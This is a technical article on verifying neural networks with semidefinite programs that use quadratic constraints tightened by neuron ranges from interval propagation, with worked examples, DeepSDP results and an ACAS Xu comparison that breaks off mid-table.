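# Tightening quadratic-constraint analysis of neural networks with local sector bounds from interval propagation

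## Neuron ranges, sectors and quadratic constraints

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. The set might contain all images that differ slightly from a given photograph in each pixel, or all encounters that an aircraft's collision-avoidance system could face within some range of positions and speeds. Testing covers only finitely many of these inputs, and a deliberate search for bad ones can miss them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a standard gradient-based attack, run for 200 steps with ten random restarts, found no small perturbation that changed a small image classifier's label for a handwritten "eight". An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same size limit that made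 the network classify the image as a "two".

Exact answers are possible in principle but take a lot of computation. For ReLU networks, finding the smallest perturbation that changes the output is an NP-complete problem. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) noted in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could need several hours for a single input to a network of 300 neurons. Many methods therefore compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain every possible output, and check that set instead. If everything in the larger set is safe, the network is safe. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because the unsafe points may be ones the network cannot produce.

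Quadratic-constraint methods belong to this one-sided family. They replace each nonlinear activation function with quadratic inequalities that its input and output must satisfy, then solve a convex optimization problem to find what those inequalities imply. An inequality that must hold for every real input describes the activation function only loosely. For a given network and input set, however, each neuron receives only a limited range of inputs, and if that range is known, tighter inequalities can be used.

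### The range of values at each neuron

A feedforward network passes a vector through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input y by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b to get the pre-activations z = Wy + b. It then applies the activation function φ to each entry of z separately, and the resulting post-activations φ(z) are the input to the next layer. The last layer usually has no activation function. The activation functions that matter most below are ReLU and tanh. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

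The basic task is to bound the output f(x) over an input set X. One picks a direction c and looks for the smallest number d for which one can prove that cᵀf(x) ≤ d for every x in X. In image classification, c might be chosen so that cᵀf(x) is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. A negative d then proves that the wrong class scores lower than the right one under every permitted perturbation. Repeating the computation for several directions encloses the outputs in a polytope.

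We can work through the steps by hand on a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1], and three ReLU neurons in its first layer.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Range | State | Range of post-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 3 | [1, 5] | active | [1, 5] |
| 2 | z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 3 | [−5, −1] | inactive | 0 |
| 3 | z₃ = x₁ − x₂ | [−2, 2] | unstable | [0, 2] |

A ReLU neuron is active if its pre-activation is never negative on the input set, so y₁ = z₁. It is inactive if its pre-activation is never positive there, so its post-activation is always zero. Only an unstable neuron, whose pre-activation can have either sign, is nonlinear on the input set.

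Interval bound propagation (IBP) produces such ranges for a whole network. Suppose each number y_j entering a layer lies within a radius r_j of a centre c_j. Then the i-th pre-activation lies in the interval

(Σ_j W_ij c_j + b_i) ± Σ_j |W_ij| r_j.

The centre passes through the layer as an ordinary input would. Each output radius is the sum of the input radii multiplied by the absolute values of the weights, since in the worst case every input is at the end of its interval that pushes the output furthest from its centre. For neuron 1, the centre is 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 and the radius is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives the interval [1, 5]. ReLU and tanh never decrease, so applying them to the two endpoints gives the output interval, which is then passed to the next layer. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes through the network.

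The first-layer ranges are exact because the inputs vary independently inside a box, but this is no longer true deeper in the network. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives s = y₁ − y₃, where y₁ lies in [1, 5] (centre 3, radius 2) and y₃ lies in [0, 2] (centre 1, radius 1). IBP gives s the range 2 ± 3, or [−1, 5], so the neuron counts as unstable. But s = −1 would need y₁ = 1 and y₃ = 2 at the same input. y₁ is 1 only at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where y₃ is 0, and y₃ is 2 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where y₁ is 3. The exact range of s is [1, 5]. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, call this loss the wrapping effect. It grows with depth because each layer's box includes combinations of values that no input can produce. Gowal and colleagues found that networks can be trained to have tight IBP bounds, but the bounds can be quite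 loose for a network trained in the ordinary way.

Linear bound propagation keeps some of the dependence that interval propagation loses. Its best-known form, CROWN (Zhang et al.), bounds each activation function from below and above by straight lines that are valid on the neuron's pre-activation range. Starting from the neuron of interest, it works backwards through the layers, replacing each activation with its upper or lower line according to the sign of its coefficient, until only a linear function of the network's inputs remains. The extreme values of this function over a box of inputs have a closed form.

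For an unstable ReLU neuron with range [l, u], the upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). For neuron 3 it is y₃ ≤ z₃/2 + 1. Neuron 1 is active and needs no approximation, so

s = y₁ − y₃ ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 3) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 + 2.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where it equals 0. The upper bound requires a lower line for y₃, and any line y₃ ≥ αz₃ with α between 0 and 1 is valid. This gives s ≤ (1 − α)x₁ + (1 + α)x₂ + 3, which has a maximum of 5 for every such α. Linear propagation therefore puts s in [0, 5], so the neuron now counts as active. The lower end of this range is one unit below the true minimum.

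Raising the second-layer neuron's lower bound by one unit, from −1 to 0, removes the relaxation error. With the range [−1, 5], the upper line would allow a post-activation as high as 5/3 when s = 1, although the true value is 1. With the range [0, 5], the post-activation equals s.

The choice of α matters in most networks, and α-CROWN tunes it for each unstable neuron by gradient steps. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, report that α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in the past two rounds of VNN-COMP, the competition for network verifiers. Their implementation first runs IBP to find the unstable neurons, then refines the ranges of hidden neurons with backward passes wherever IBP is not exact, and finally bounds the output. The refinement tightens pre-activation ranges, which leaves fewer neurons unstable and shrinks the gap between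 the two lines at those that remain unstable.

### From a range to a quadratic constraint

Straight lines are one way to describe an activation function on an interval. Control theorists have long used another, the sector. A function φ with φ(0) = 0 lies in the sector [α, β] if its graph stays between the two lines through the origin with slopes α and β. (These are the conventional letters; this α has nothing to do with the adjustable slope in α-CROWN.) One inequality expresses the condition:

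(φ(z) − αz)(βz − φ(z)) ≥ 0.

The product is nonnegative exactly when φ(z) lies between αz and βz. Both ReLU and tanh lie in the sector [0, 1] for every real z. The two lines can also pass through another point on the graph of φ, and z and φ(z) in the formula then become differences from that point. Analyzing a feedback system requires this version when its neurons have nonzero values at equilibrium.

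A sector that holds for all real numbers is a global sector. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) observe in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that global sectors are often too coarse for stability analysis. They define a local sector by the same inequality, required only for z in a given interval. On [−1, 1], for instance, tanh lies between lines of slope 0.76 and 1, a much narrower sector than the global one. For ReLU, the local sector is [1, 1] on the range of an active neuron and [0, 0] on that of an inactive neuron, but it remains [0, 1] for an unstable neuron, however narrow the interval.

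The sector inequality is a quadratic constraint (QC), meaning a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of the activation function satisfies. Slope bounds give another kind of QC. They limit the slope of the line joining any two points of the graph, and because every neuron applies the same φ, the two points can belong to different neurons. Such a QC links neurons that separate sector constraints leave unconnected. If z lies in [l, u], then (z − l)(u − z) ≥ 0, so a range also gives a QC. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) combines these constraints into a general verification method. The method replaces the activation functions with the QCs. Anything it proves about every set of values that satisfies the QCs also holds for the real network, because the network's values satisfy them for every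 input.

### Proving a bound by adding constraints

Suppose one wants a lower bound on s in the example. Neuron 2 contributes nothing and neuron 1 is active, so s = x₁ + x₂ + 3 − y₃, and the only nonlinearity left is y₃. The known facts are 1 − x₁² ≥ 0 and 1 − x₂² ≥ 0, which express the input ranges, and the sector constraint y₃(z₃ − y₃) ≥ 0 for neuron 3. Give these three the weights 1/3, 1 and 1. Multiplying out confirms the identity

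s − 2/3 = ⅓(1 − x₁²) + (1 − x₂²) + y₃(z₃ − y₃) + ⅓(x₁ + (3/2)(1 − y₃))² + (x₂ + ½(1 + y₃))².

The first three terms on the right are nonnegative for every permitted input, and the last two are squares, so s ≥ 2/3. The proof consists of three weights and a check that what remains after subtracting the weighted constraints is nonnegative.

This is the S-procedure, and its weights are the multipliers. The multiplier of an inequality must be nonnegative, since a negative one would reverse the inequality. An equality can have a multiplier of either sign, which is one reason it helps to know whether a ReLU neuron is active or inactive.

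We can find good multipliers by optimization, treating the three multipliers and the bound d as unknowns. Let v = (x₁, x₂, y₃, 1). The remainder, which is s − d minus the weighted constraints, is quadratic, so it equals vᵀMv for some symmetric 4 × 4 matrix M. If M has no negative eigenvalue, the remainder is never negative and the bound holds. Because every entry of M is linear in the unknowns, this condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Maximizing d subject to it is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem for which reliable solvers exist. In the example, the optimum is d = 3 − 4/√3, or about 0.69, with multipliers of about 0.29, 0.87 and 0.87. Adding the linear conditions y₃ ≥ 0 and y₃ ≥ z₃ does not improve it.

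The SDP gives 0.69, where linear propagation gave 0 and IBP gave −1. It still misses the true minimum of 1, although the constraints on y₃ together describe ReLU exactly. The loss comes from the S-procedure. In *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, Pólik and Terlaky (2007) trace the method to work by Lur'e and Postnikov in the 1940s. Yakubovich supplied the theory some thirty years later, proving that if there is a single quadratic constraint and some point satisfies it strictly, a suitable multiplier exists whenever the conclusion is true. With several constraints, a true conclusion may have no suitable multipliers. Pólik and Terlaky give an example with four constraints, u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0. Together they imply uv ≥ 1, yet no weighted sum of the four, even with trivially true inequalities added, yields that conclusion. A network supplies at least one constraint per neuron, so some looseness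 is normal. Extra or narrower constraints can reduce it because they give the solver more to add up.

For a full network, Fazlyab and colleagues stack the inputs, all the post-activations and the number 1 into one vector. Their LMI is a sum of three matrices, one each for the input set, the activation functions and the property to be proved. A solution certifies the property for every input in the set, but failure to find one does not show that the property is false.

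### What the SDP costs

Solving the LMI takes a lot of computation because its matrix has a row and a column for every neuron. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SDP verifiers as optimizing over a dense n × n matrix that couples n neurons. The work grows roughly as n³, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies it by about eight. Slope bounds between all pairs of neurons add more work because the number of multipliers grows as n². A thousand neurons form almost half a million pairs. In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues on random ReLU networks with ten inputs, the average solution time rose from 0.82 seconds with one hidden layer to 165 seconds with five.

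A propagation pass involves no such matrix. IBP needs two matrix products per layer. CROWN needs more computation, but Zhang and colleagues could use it to certify an input to a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. According to Chiu and colleagues, SDP relaxations become computationally prohibitive beyond roughly that size, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

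The combined method propagates ranges through the network, uses them to narrow the constraint on each neuron, and then solves the SDP with the narrowed constraints. It is attractive because an IBP pass takes very little computation compared with solving the SDP, and it can even make the SDP faster to solve. Khalife and colleagues delete inactive neurons from the problem and replace active ones with the identity, so only the unstable neurons need a ReLU constraint. In the small example, this reduced three neurons to one. The further gain from ranges tighter than IBP's is harder to predict in general. It depends on how many neurons change state or how far their sectors narrow, and tighter ranges take longer to compute.

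### Where a local constraint holds

A local constraint holds only while the pre-activation stays in the range used to derive it, and a proof that uses the constraint outside that range is invalid. In the example, x₁ = −3 and x₂ = −1 give z₁ = −1. Neuron 1 is then off, so the equation y₁ = z₁, which the proof of s ≥ 2/3 relied on, is false. The bound also fails, because s is now 0.

When the task is to bound outputs over a fixed input set, the condition holds automatically, because propagation starts from the whole set and the ranges cover every relevant input. However, LeCates and Wu point out that their tool, like other leading verifiers, uses floating-point arithmetic, so its bounds are sound only up to rounding error. If rounding makes an interval slightly too narrow, a neuron could be wrongly labeled active.

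Local sectors are harder to justify in feedback control, where the network's input is the current state of a physical system and its output changes that state, so the next state may not stay where the sectors are valid. Yin and colleagues choose an interval for each first-layer pre-activation, centred on its value at the equilibrium, and propagate the intervals through the remaining layers to obtain local sectors. They then use an SDP to find an ellipsoid of states. Every state in the ellipsoid must keep the first-layer pre-activations inside the chosen intervals, so that the sectors are valid at the current step. Trajectories that start in the ellipsoid must also stay in it, so that the sectors remain valid at later steps.

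More recent work on controllers also uses constraints that hold only locally. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) rejects global sectors as too conservative and obtains local ones by IBP. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) defines sectors so that they need hold only on a stated compact set. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction--Diffusion PDEs* (2026) considers a system governed by partial differential equations, and its quadratic constraints hold only while the state remains in an admissible set.

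Choosing the size of the assumed set therefore involves a trade-off. Widening the interval for a tanh neuron from [−1, 1] to [−3, 3] lowers the smaller slope of its sector from 0.76 to 0.33, and the SDP may fail to yield a proof. A narrower interval gives tighter constraints, but the proof can cover only states close to the equilibrium.

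## Output bounds for ReLU networks with DeepSDP

DeepSDP is a semidefinite program (SDP) that Fazlyab and colleagues developed to bound a network's output. Their 2019 paper, whose journal version appeared in 2022, was the first to fully describe how to combine neuron ranges with an SDP for ReLU networks. The construction starts from facts about ReLU that hold for every real pre-activation.

### ReLU as a set of quadratic constraints

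Let neuron i have pre-activation z_i and post-activation y_i. Then y_i = max(0, z_i) exactly when

y_i ≥ 0, y_i ≥ z_i and y_i(z_i − y_i) = 0.

The equation means y_i is either 0 or z_i, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The equation is the constraint for the sector [0, 1] with an equals sign, because the graph of ReLU lies entirely on the two edges of that sector.

Slope bounds supply a further constraint for each pair of neurons i and j. For ReLU the slopes lie between 0 and 1, so

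(y_i − y_j)(z_i − z_j − y_i + y_j) ≥ 0.

If z_i is larger than z_j, then y_i − y_j is between 0 and z_i − z_j. Fazlyab and colleagues call this a constraint for repeated nonlinearities. It follows from the three facts about each neuron, so it rules out no real values of y_i and y_j that those facts allow. It can still improve the bound, because the S-procedure can only add up the constraints it is given, and this one contains products of values from two neurons.

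Multiplying each fact by a multiplier and adding gives

Σ_i [λ_i y_i(z_i − y_i) + ν_i(y_i − z_i) + η_i y_i] + Σ_{i<j} λ_ij (y_i − y_j)(z_i − z_j − y_i + y_j) ≥ 0.

Here ν_i, η_i and λ_ij must be nonnegative, while each λ_i can have either sign.

### What changes when a neuron's state is known

If neuron i is active or inactive over the whole range of z_i, some of these inequalities become equations, and the sector reduces to a single line.

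| State | Sector | Sector equation | Multiplier ν_i of y_i − z_i | Multiplier η_i of y_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | [0, 1] | y_i(z_i − y_i) = 0 | nonnegative | nonnegative |
| Active | [1, 1] | (y_i − z_i)² = 0 | any sign | nonnegative |
| Inactive | [0, 0] | y_i² = 0 | nonnegative | any sign |

An active neuron has y_i = z_i, so ν_i can have any sign. An inactive neuron has y_i = 0, so η_i can have any sign. If two neurons are both active, y_i − y_j equals z_i − z_j and the second factor of the pair constraint is zero. If both are inactive, the first factor is zero. The product is zero in both cases, so λ_ij can have any sign. If one neuron is active and the other inactive, the product is usually positive, so λ_ij must stay nonnegative.

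Removing the sign constraint on a multiplier can tighten the bound but cannot loosen it. The SDP searches over the multipliers for the smallest provable d, and every combination that was available before is still available, so the minimum cannot rise. The collapsed sector needs a separate argument because (y_i − z_i)² = 0 replaces the old equation y_i(z_i − y_i) = 0 instead of being added to it. The bound still does not loosen, because the multiplier of the square can be as large as necessary. In the limit, the proof only has to work where y_i = z_i, and there the old equation holds trivially. This limit is equivalent to substituting z_i for y_i, which is why later methods remove such neurons.

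Neuron 1 of the two-input example shows what a free sign is worth. Its pre-activation z₁ lies in [1, 5], so y₁ − z₁ is always zero. Suppose one ignores the neuron's state and looks for an upper bound on y₁ − z₁ using the global facts and the range. The best provable bound is 1/3, and the proof is the identity

1/3 − (y₁ − z₁) = ⅓ y₁(z₁ − y₁) + (1/12)(z₁ − 1)(5 − z₁) + ⅓(y₁ − z₁/2 − 3/2)².

The first term on the right is zero and the others are nonnegative. Once the neuron is classified as active, ν₁ can be −1. The constraint then gives y₁ − z₁ ≤ 0 directly, which removes the error of 1/3.

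### The matrix, and a term missing from the printed lemma

To hand these constraints to a solver, one writes the weighted sum as a quadratic form in the vector (z, y, 1), where z and y list all the pre-activations and post-activations. Let a_i and b_i be the lower and upper slopes of neuron i's sector. Its sector term is then

λ_i(y_i − a_i z_i)(b_i z_i − y_i) = λ_i[−a_i b_i z_i² + (a_i + b_i)z_i y_i − y_i²].

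Collecting the pair multipliers into the matrix T = Σ_{i<j} λ_ij(e_i − e_j)(e_i − e_j)ᵀ, where e_i is the i-th unit vector, turns the pair terms into yᵀT(z − y). Doubling everything to avoid fractions gives a symmetric matrix Q with these quadratic blocks:

- Q₁₁, which multiplies z with z, is −2 diag(a_i b_i λ_i).
- Q₁₂, which multiplies z with y, is diag((a_i + b_i)λ_i) + T.
- Q₂₂, which multiplies y with y, is −2(diag(λ) + T).

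The linear terms fill the remaining blocks, with Q₁₃ = −ν, Q₂₃ = ν + η and Q₃₃ = 0.

Lemma 4 of the paper, which states the local constraint, misprints Q₂₂ as −2T, omitting diag(λ). The expansion above contains −λ_i y_i² whatever the neuron's state, and Lemma 3, the global version, includes the diag(λ) term. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025), which obtains the global constraints by a different route, also includes this term in its matrix.

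The missing diag(λ) matters to anyone who implements the formula as printed. The sector term should be zero on real network values, but without diag(λ) it leaves 2λ_i y_i². If λ_i is negative, the constraint is false whenever y_i is positive, and a proof that uses it may be invalid. Requiring λ_i ≥ 0 makes the constraint valid but weaker. In a network with one hidden layer and no pair constraints, the printed block is zero. A semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has only zeros in that row and column, so the solver would have to set λ_i to zero for every active or unstable neuron whose input weights are not all zero. The proof could not then use the sector equations of these neurons.

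Lemma 4 also puts the local slopes into the linear terms. For an active neuron, this replaces y_i ≥ 0 with a second copy of y_i ≥ z_i, and for an inactive one, it replaces y_i ≥ z_i with a second copy of y_i ≥ 0. The result is valid but loses the replaced inequalities, which are also true. Keeping the global linear terms and relaxing only the sign constraints, as in the table, retains these inequalities with no extra computation.

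### Assembling the linear matrix inequality

As before, let v stack the inputs, all post-activations and the number 1. We omit the pre-activations because each is a linear function of v. Substituting these functions into Q gives a matrix M_mid for which vᵀM_mid v is twice the weighted sum of activation constraints. A second matrix, M_in, encodes the input set. For inputs between l_k and u_k, it uses the constraints (x_k − l_k)(u_k − x_k) ≥ 0 with nonnegative multipliers. A third matrix, M_out, encodes 2(cᵀf(x) − d).

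DeepSDP minimizes d subject to

M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

where the symbol ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. For a vector v that the real network produces, the contributions of M_in and M_mid are nonnegative, yet the total is at most zero. The contribution of M_out must therefore be at most zero, which means cᵀf(x) ≤ d.

For this argument, the activation constraints need to hold only at pre-activations the network can reach. An early version of the theorem required them to hold for every real vector z, a condition that local constraints do not satisfy. In a later revision, Fazlyab and colleagues require them to hold only at pre-activations the inputs can produce, and constraints built from the IBP ranges meet this condition.

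### The two-input network

In the example, the second-layer neuron, neuron 4, receives s = y₁ − y₃. Its post-activation y₄ is the network's output. The vector v is then (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄, 1), so the LMI has a 7 × 7 matrix. IBP gave s the range [−1, 5], which leaves neuron 4 unstable, while linear propagation gave [0, 5], which makes it active. The two ranges give the following constraints.

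| Part of the network | s in [−1, 5]: neuron 4 unstable | s in [0, 5]: neuron 4 active |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | x₁² ≤ 1, x₂² ≤ 1 | the same |
| Neuron 1 | y₁ = z₁, (y₁ − z₁)² = 0, y₁ ≥ 0 | the same |
| Neuron 2 | y₂ = 0, y₂² = 0, y₂ ≥ z₂ | the same |
| Neuron 3 | y₃(z₃ − y₃) = 0, y₃ ≥ 0, y₃ ≥ z₃ | the same |
| Neuron 4 | y₄(s − y₄) = 0, y₄ ≥ s, y₄ ≥ 0 | (y₄ − s)² = 0, y₄ = s, y₄ ≥ 0 |
| Neurons 1 and 4 as a pair | slope product ≥ 0 | slope product = 0 |
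| The other five pairs | slope product ≥ 0 | the same |

The better range does not change the output bounds. DeepSDP places y₄ between 0.69 and 5 in both columns, while the true range is [1, 5]. The lower bound follows from y₄ ≥ s, which holds in either state, and s ≥ 0.69 from the previous section. The upper bound is already exact with the global sector equation.

The difference appears when y₄ is combined with other quantities. The safety sets in DeepSDP may involve the input as well as the output, so one can ask for an upper bound on y₄ − x₁ − x₂. With neuron 4 active, the identity

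3 − (y₄ − x₁ − x₂) = −(y₄ − s) − (y₁ − z₁) + y₃

proves the exact bound of 3. It gives two constraints the multiplier −1, which is allowed only because neurons 1 and 4 are both active. If neuron 4 counts as unstable and one leaves out the pair constraints, no choice of multipliers can prove a bound below 10/3. The reason is the error of 1/3 found above for neuron 1. When x₁ = x₂, y₃ is zero and s equals z₁, so the relaxation lets y₄ exceed s by as much as it let y₁ exceed z₁.

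The pair constraint for neurons 1 and 4 counteracts this error. Since y₁ = z₁ and z₁ − s = y₃, it becomes

(y₁ − y₄)(y₃ − (y₁ − y₄)) ≥ 0,

which places y₄ between s and y₁. When y₃ is zero these two values coincide, and y₄ has no room to exceed s. A constraint linking neurons in different layers can thus supply some of the information that a loose range failed to provide.

Azuma and colleagues studied when DeepSDP's bound is exact. They treat DeepSDP without local constraints as the dual of a relaxed quadratic program. They prove that for a network with a single neuron, the bound on its post-activation is exact if the midpoint of its pre-activation range is not negative. This agrees with the example, where the bound on y₁ alone is exact and the error appears only in the difference y₁ − z₁.

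They also state that the bound is exact for every network with one hidden layer when the input set is a ball. A small example contradicts this. Let x range over the unit disc, and let six neurons receive w·x and −w·x for three unit vectors w at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°. The six post-activations add up to the sum of |w·x| over the three vectors, which is at most 2. The global constraints without pairs cannot give a bound below 3/√2, or about 2.12.

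### Which pairs are worth including

The number of neuron pairs grows quickly with the size of the network, so it matters which pair constraints tighten the bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues found that constraints between neurons in different layers helped, but dropping those between neurons in the same layer did not loosen their bounds. On random networks with two inputs, two outputs and ten neurons per layer, including the pair constraints shrank the polytope that encloses the outputs, especially in deep networks.

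The size of this benefit is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper described the pair constraints as very effective for networks with several layers, but the later revision says only that they were "sometimes very effective". Both versions report that most pairs are redundant. Fazlyab and colleagues could not tell in advance which pairs would matter, and they consider including every pair infeasible even for a medium-sized network. An alternative that takes less computation is to improve the ranges, which adds no multipliers to the SDP.

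### Bounding the next state of a controlled system

Fazlyab and colleagues used DeepSDP's ability to combine a network's inputs and outputs in a small control problem. The system's two-dimensional state x becomes Ax + Bu at each time step, where the network computes the control u from x. They trained the network, which has hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, to imitate a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. Two further ReLU layers clip its output to [−1, 1], so DeepSDP analyzes the clipping as part of the network.

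The aim was to find a square of states that the system never leaves. For the square of states with coordinates of at most ε in absolute value, each SDP gave one side of a polytope enclosing all possible next states. If the polytope fits inside the square, no trajectory that starts in the square can leave it. The largest square for which this worked had ε = 0.65, whereas the controller's limits allow coordinates up to 5. The local constraints are valid here because each SDP covers a single step from a fixed set of states.

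### Bounds and running times on random networks

The main numerical comparison uses random ReLU networks with ten inputs, one output and one to five hidden layers. For each depth, Fazlyab and colleagues generated 100 networks with normally distributed weights and biases, and let each input vary within 0.2 of 1. They computed an upper bound on the output with four methods: mixed-integer programming, which finds the exact maximum by searching over the states of the neurons; DeepSDP; an earlier SDP by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang; and a linear program by Wong and Kolter. The table gives the average bounds, with average running times in seconds in brackets.

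| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | Earlier SDP | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 (0.04) | 1.12 (0.82) | 1.13 (0.55) | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 (25.96) | 2.52 (8.26) | 2.74 (4.71) | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 (34.18) | 12.21 (31.20) | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 (78.95) | 54.15 (94.74) | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 (164.63) | 266.3 (207.77) | 3,004.9 |

With one hidden layer, DeepSDP and the earlier SDP both come within about 6% of the exact maximum, and the exact method is faster than either. With two layers, DeepSDP's average bound is 24% too high, the earlier SDP's is 34% too high, and the linear program's is almost four times the true value. The linear program took negligible time in both cases.

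The table gives no exact values from three layers on, so it is unclear how much of the growth in the bounds is error and how much is growth in the true maximum. The gaps between the methods' bounds widen with depth. At five layers, DeepSDP's bound is 18% below the earlier SDP's, and the linear program's bound is nearly 14 times DeepSDP's. DeepSDP was slower than the earlier SDP up to three layers and faster at four and five.

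These times come from a five-core personal computer with 8 GB of memory. They cannot be converted into a time per neuron because the paper does not give the width of the hidden layers. An earlier draft varied the width of networks with one hidden layer. Going from 200 to 3,000 neurons multiplied DeepSDP's solution time by almost 1,000, and the earlier SDP ran out of memory at 1,600. Later work has tried to reduce the computation required. The code repository *nn sdp* implements Chordal-DeepSDP, a version that exploits the many zeros in the LMI's matrix, while Chiu and colleagues move part of the SDP's reasoning into bound propagation.

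The table also doesn't show how much the neuron ranges contributed. Fazlyab and colleagues ran IBP before every experiment and never repeated one without it or with tighter ranges, so DeepSDP's lead over the other relaxations reflects all its constraints together (global, local and pairwise). Isolating the effect of the ranges requires using the same network and SDP and changing only how the ranges are computed. Such a comparison exists for aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

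## Collision-avoidance networks: measuring what tighter neuron ranges add

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used dynamic programming to compute a very large table of what to advise in each encounter, then trained neural networks to approximate the table in less memory. These networks became a standard verification benchmark, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with five inputs for the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs. Each output scores one advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The networks are paired with ten safety properties, for 186 problems in total.

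Property 1 concerns encounters with a distant and much slower aircraft. It requires y₁, the score for "clear of conflict", to be at most 1500. In May 2026, Khalife and colleagues used the property's input set to compare three versions of one SDP. Two differ only in how they compute the neuron ranges, a comparison the DeepSDP experiments did not include.

### Ranges as constraints, and neurons that drop out

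All three versions begin with IBP. Khalife and colleagues supplement the usual ReLU constraints with the box constraint (z − l)(u − z) ≥ 0 for each pre-activation and a matching one for each post-activation.

In the ReLU constraints of the previous section, a range served only to settle a neuron's state. With box constraints, its width matters too. Suppose an unstable neuron has the range [−r, r]. The identity

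(z + r)/2 − y = (r² − z²)/(4r) + y(z − y)/r + (y − z/2 − r/2)²/r

then proves that y ≤ (z + r)/2, which is the upper line that CROWN uses. At z = 0 the true post-activation is 0, but this line permits values up to r/2. Halving the range therefore halves the error, even though the neuron stays unstable.

Removing the neurons whose state is known shrinks the SDP. For an inactive neuron, Khalife and colleagues delete its row of incoming weights, its bias and its column of outgoing weights. If half the neurons have a known state, removing them cuts the computation about eightfold.

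### Coupling neurons in blocks

The constraints so far treat each neuron separately. To link neurons, Khalife and colleagues draw on Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, describes every quadratic inequality, without linear or constant terms, that a group of n ReLU neurons satisfies. For a fixed sign pattern of the pre-activations, z and y are both linear functions of the absolute values |z_i|, which can be any nonnegative numbers. A quadratic inequality in z and y then becomes one in the |z_i|, and its matrix must be copositive, meaning that its quadratic form is nonnegative for every vector with no negative entries. Each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns adds one such condition, so a group of 300 neurons would have 2³⁰⁰.

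Khalife and colleagues use a much smaller set from the same paper. Let p_i = y_i − z_i, the amount by which ReLU raises the pre-activation. Neither y_i nor p_i is ever negative, so for any two neurons the products

y_i y_j, p_i p_j, y_i p_j and y_j p_i

are nonnegative as well, and each can have its own multiplier. The S-procedure cannot form such products by itself, which was the difficulty in Pólik and Terlaky's example. DeepSDP's pair constraint supplies some of this information. Since y_i p_i = 0 for every neuron, its slope product equals y_i p_j + y_j p_i, the sum of two of the four products under one shared multiplier.

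Coupling all 300 neurons would take 44,850 pairs and 179,400 products. Khalife and colleagues instead divide the unstable neurons into blocks of at most 10 and couple only neurons in the same block, which leaves at most 5,400 products. A block may contain neurons from different layers. They also describe the option of grouping neurons in the same layer whose incoming weights point in similar directions.

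### Polytope propagation

The third version of the SDP replaces the IBP ranges with narrower ones. IBP describes the post-activations of a layer by a box, whereas polytope propagation encloses them in a polytope that can exclude some combinations no input produces. The procedure for one layer is as follows:

1. Choose a set of directions a. For each one, solve an SDP for the smallest provable upper bound on aᵀy, where y is the vector of the layer's post-activations. These bounds define the polytope.
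2. For each neuron in the next layer, solve two linear programs to find the smallest and largest pre-activation over the polytope.
3. Intersect the result with the IBP range, remove any neuron whose state is now known, and move on to the next layer.

The choice of directions determines how much this helps. If the directions only bound each neuron from above and below, the polytope is another box. Khalife and colleagues add 25 right-singular vectors of the next layer's weight matrix, the combinations of post-activations that the matrix amplifies most.

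In the two-input example, the second-layer neuron receives s = y₁ − y₃, so its weights are 1, 0 and −1. With separate bounds on y₁ and y₃, the linear program gives s ≥ −1, the same as IBP. The singular vector of this weight matrix points along y₁ − y₃, and bounding that combination with the SDP gives s ≥ 0.69, so the neuron is active.

Khalife and colleagues leave out the block coupling during propagation because every direction already needs its own SDP, and they judged that coupling would not narrow the hidden layers' ranges enough to justify the extra time. They restore it in the final SDP that bounds the outputs.

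### The gain on property 1

The table gives the average width of the interval for y₁ across the ACAS Xu networks. For comparison, Khalife and colleagues ran α-CROWN and two other tools, NNV and CORA, which propagate geometric sets called star sets and zonotopes. The SDP times are average solver times for one bound, while the other tools' times cover a whole network.

| Method | Neuron ranges | Width of y₁ | Time |
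|---|---|---|---|
| SDP, exact ReLU constraints | IBP | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
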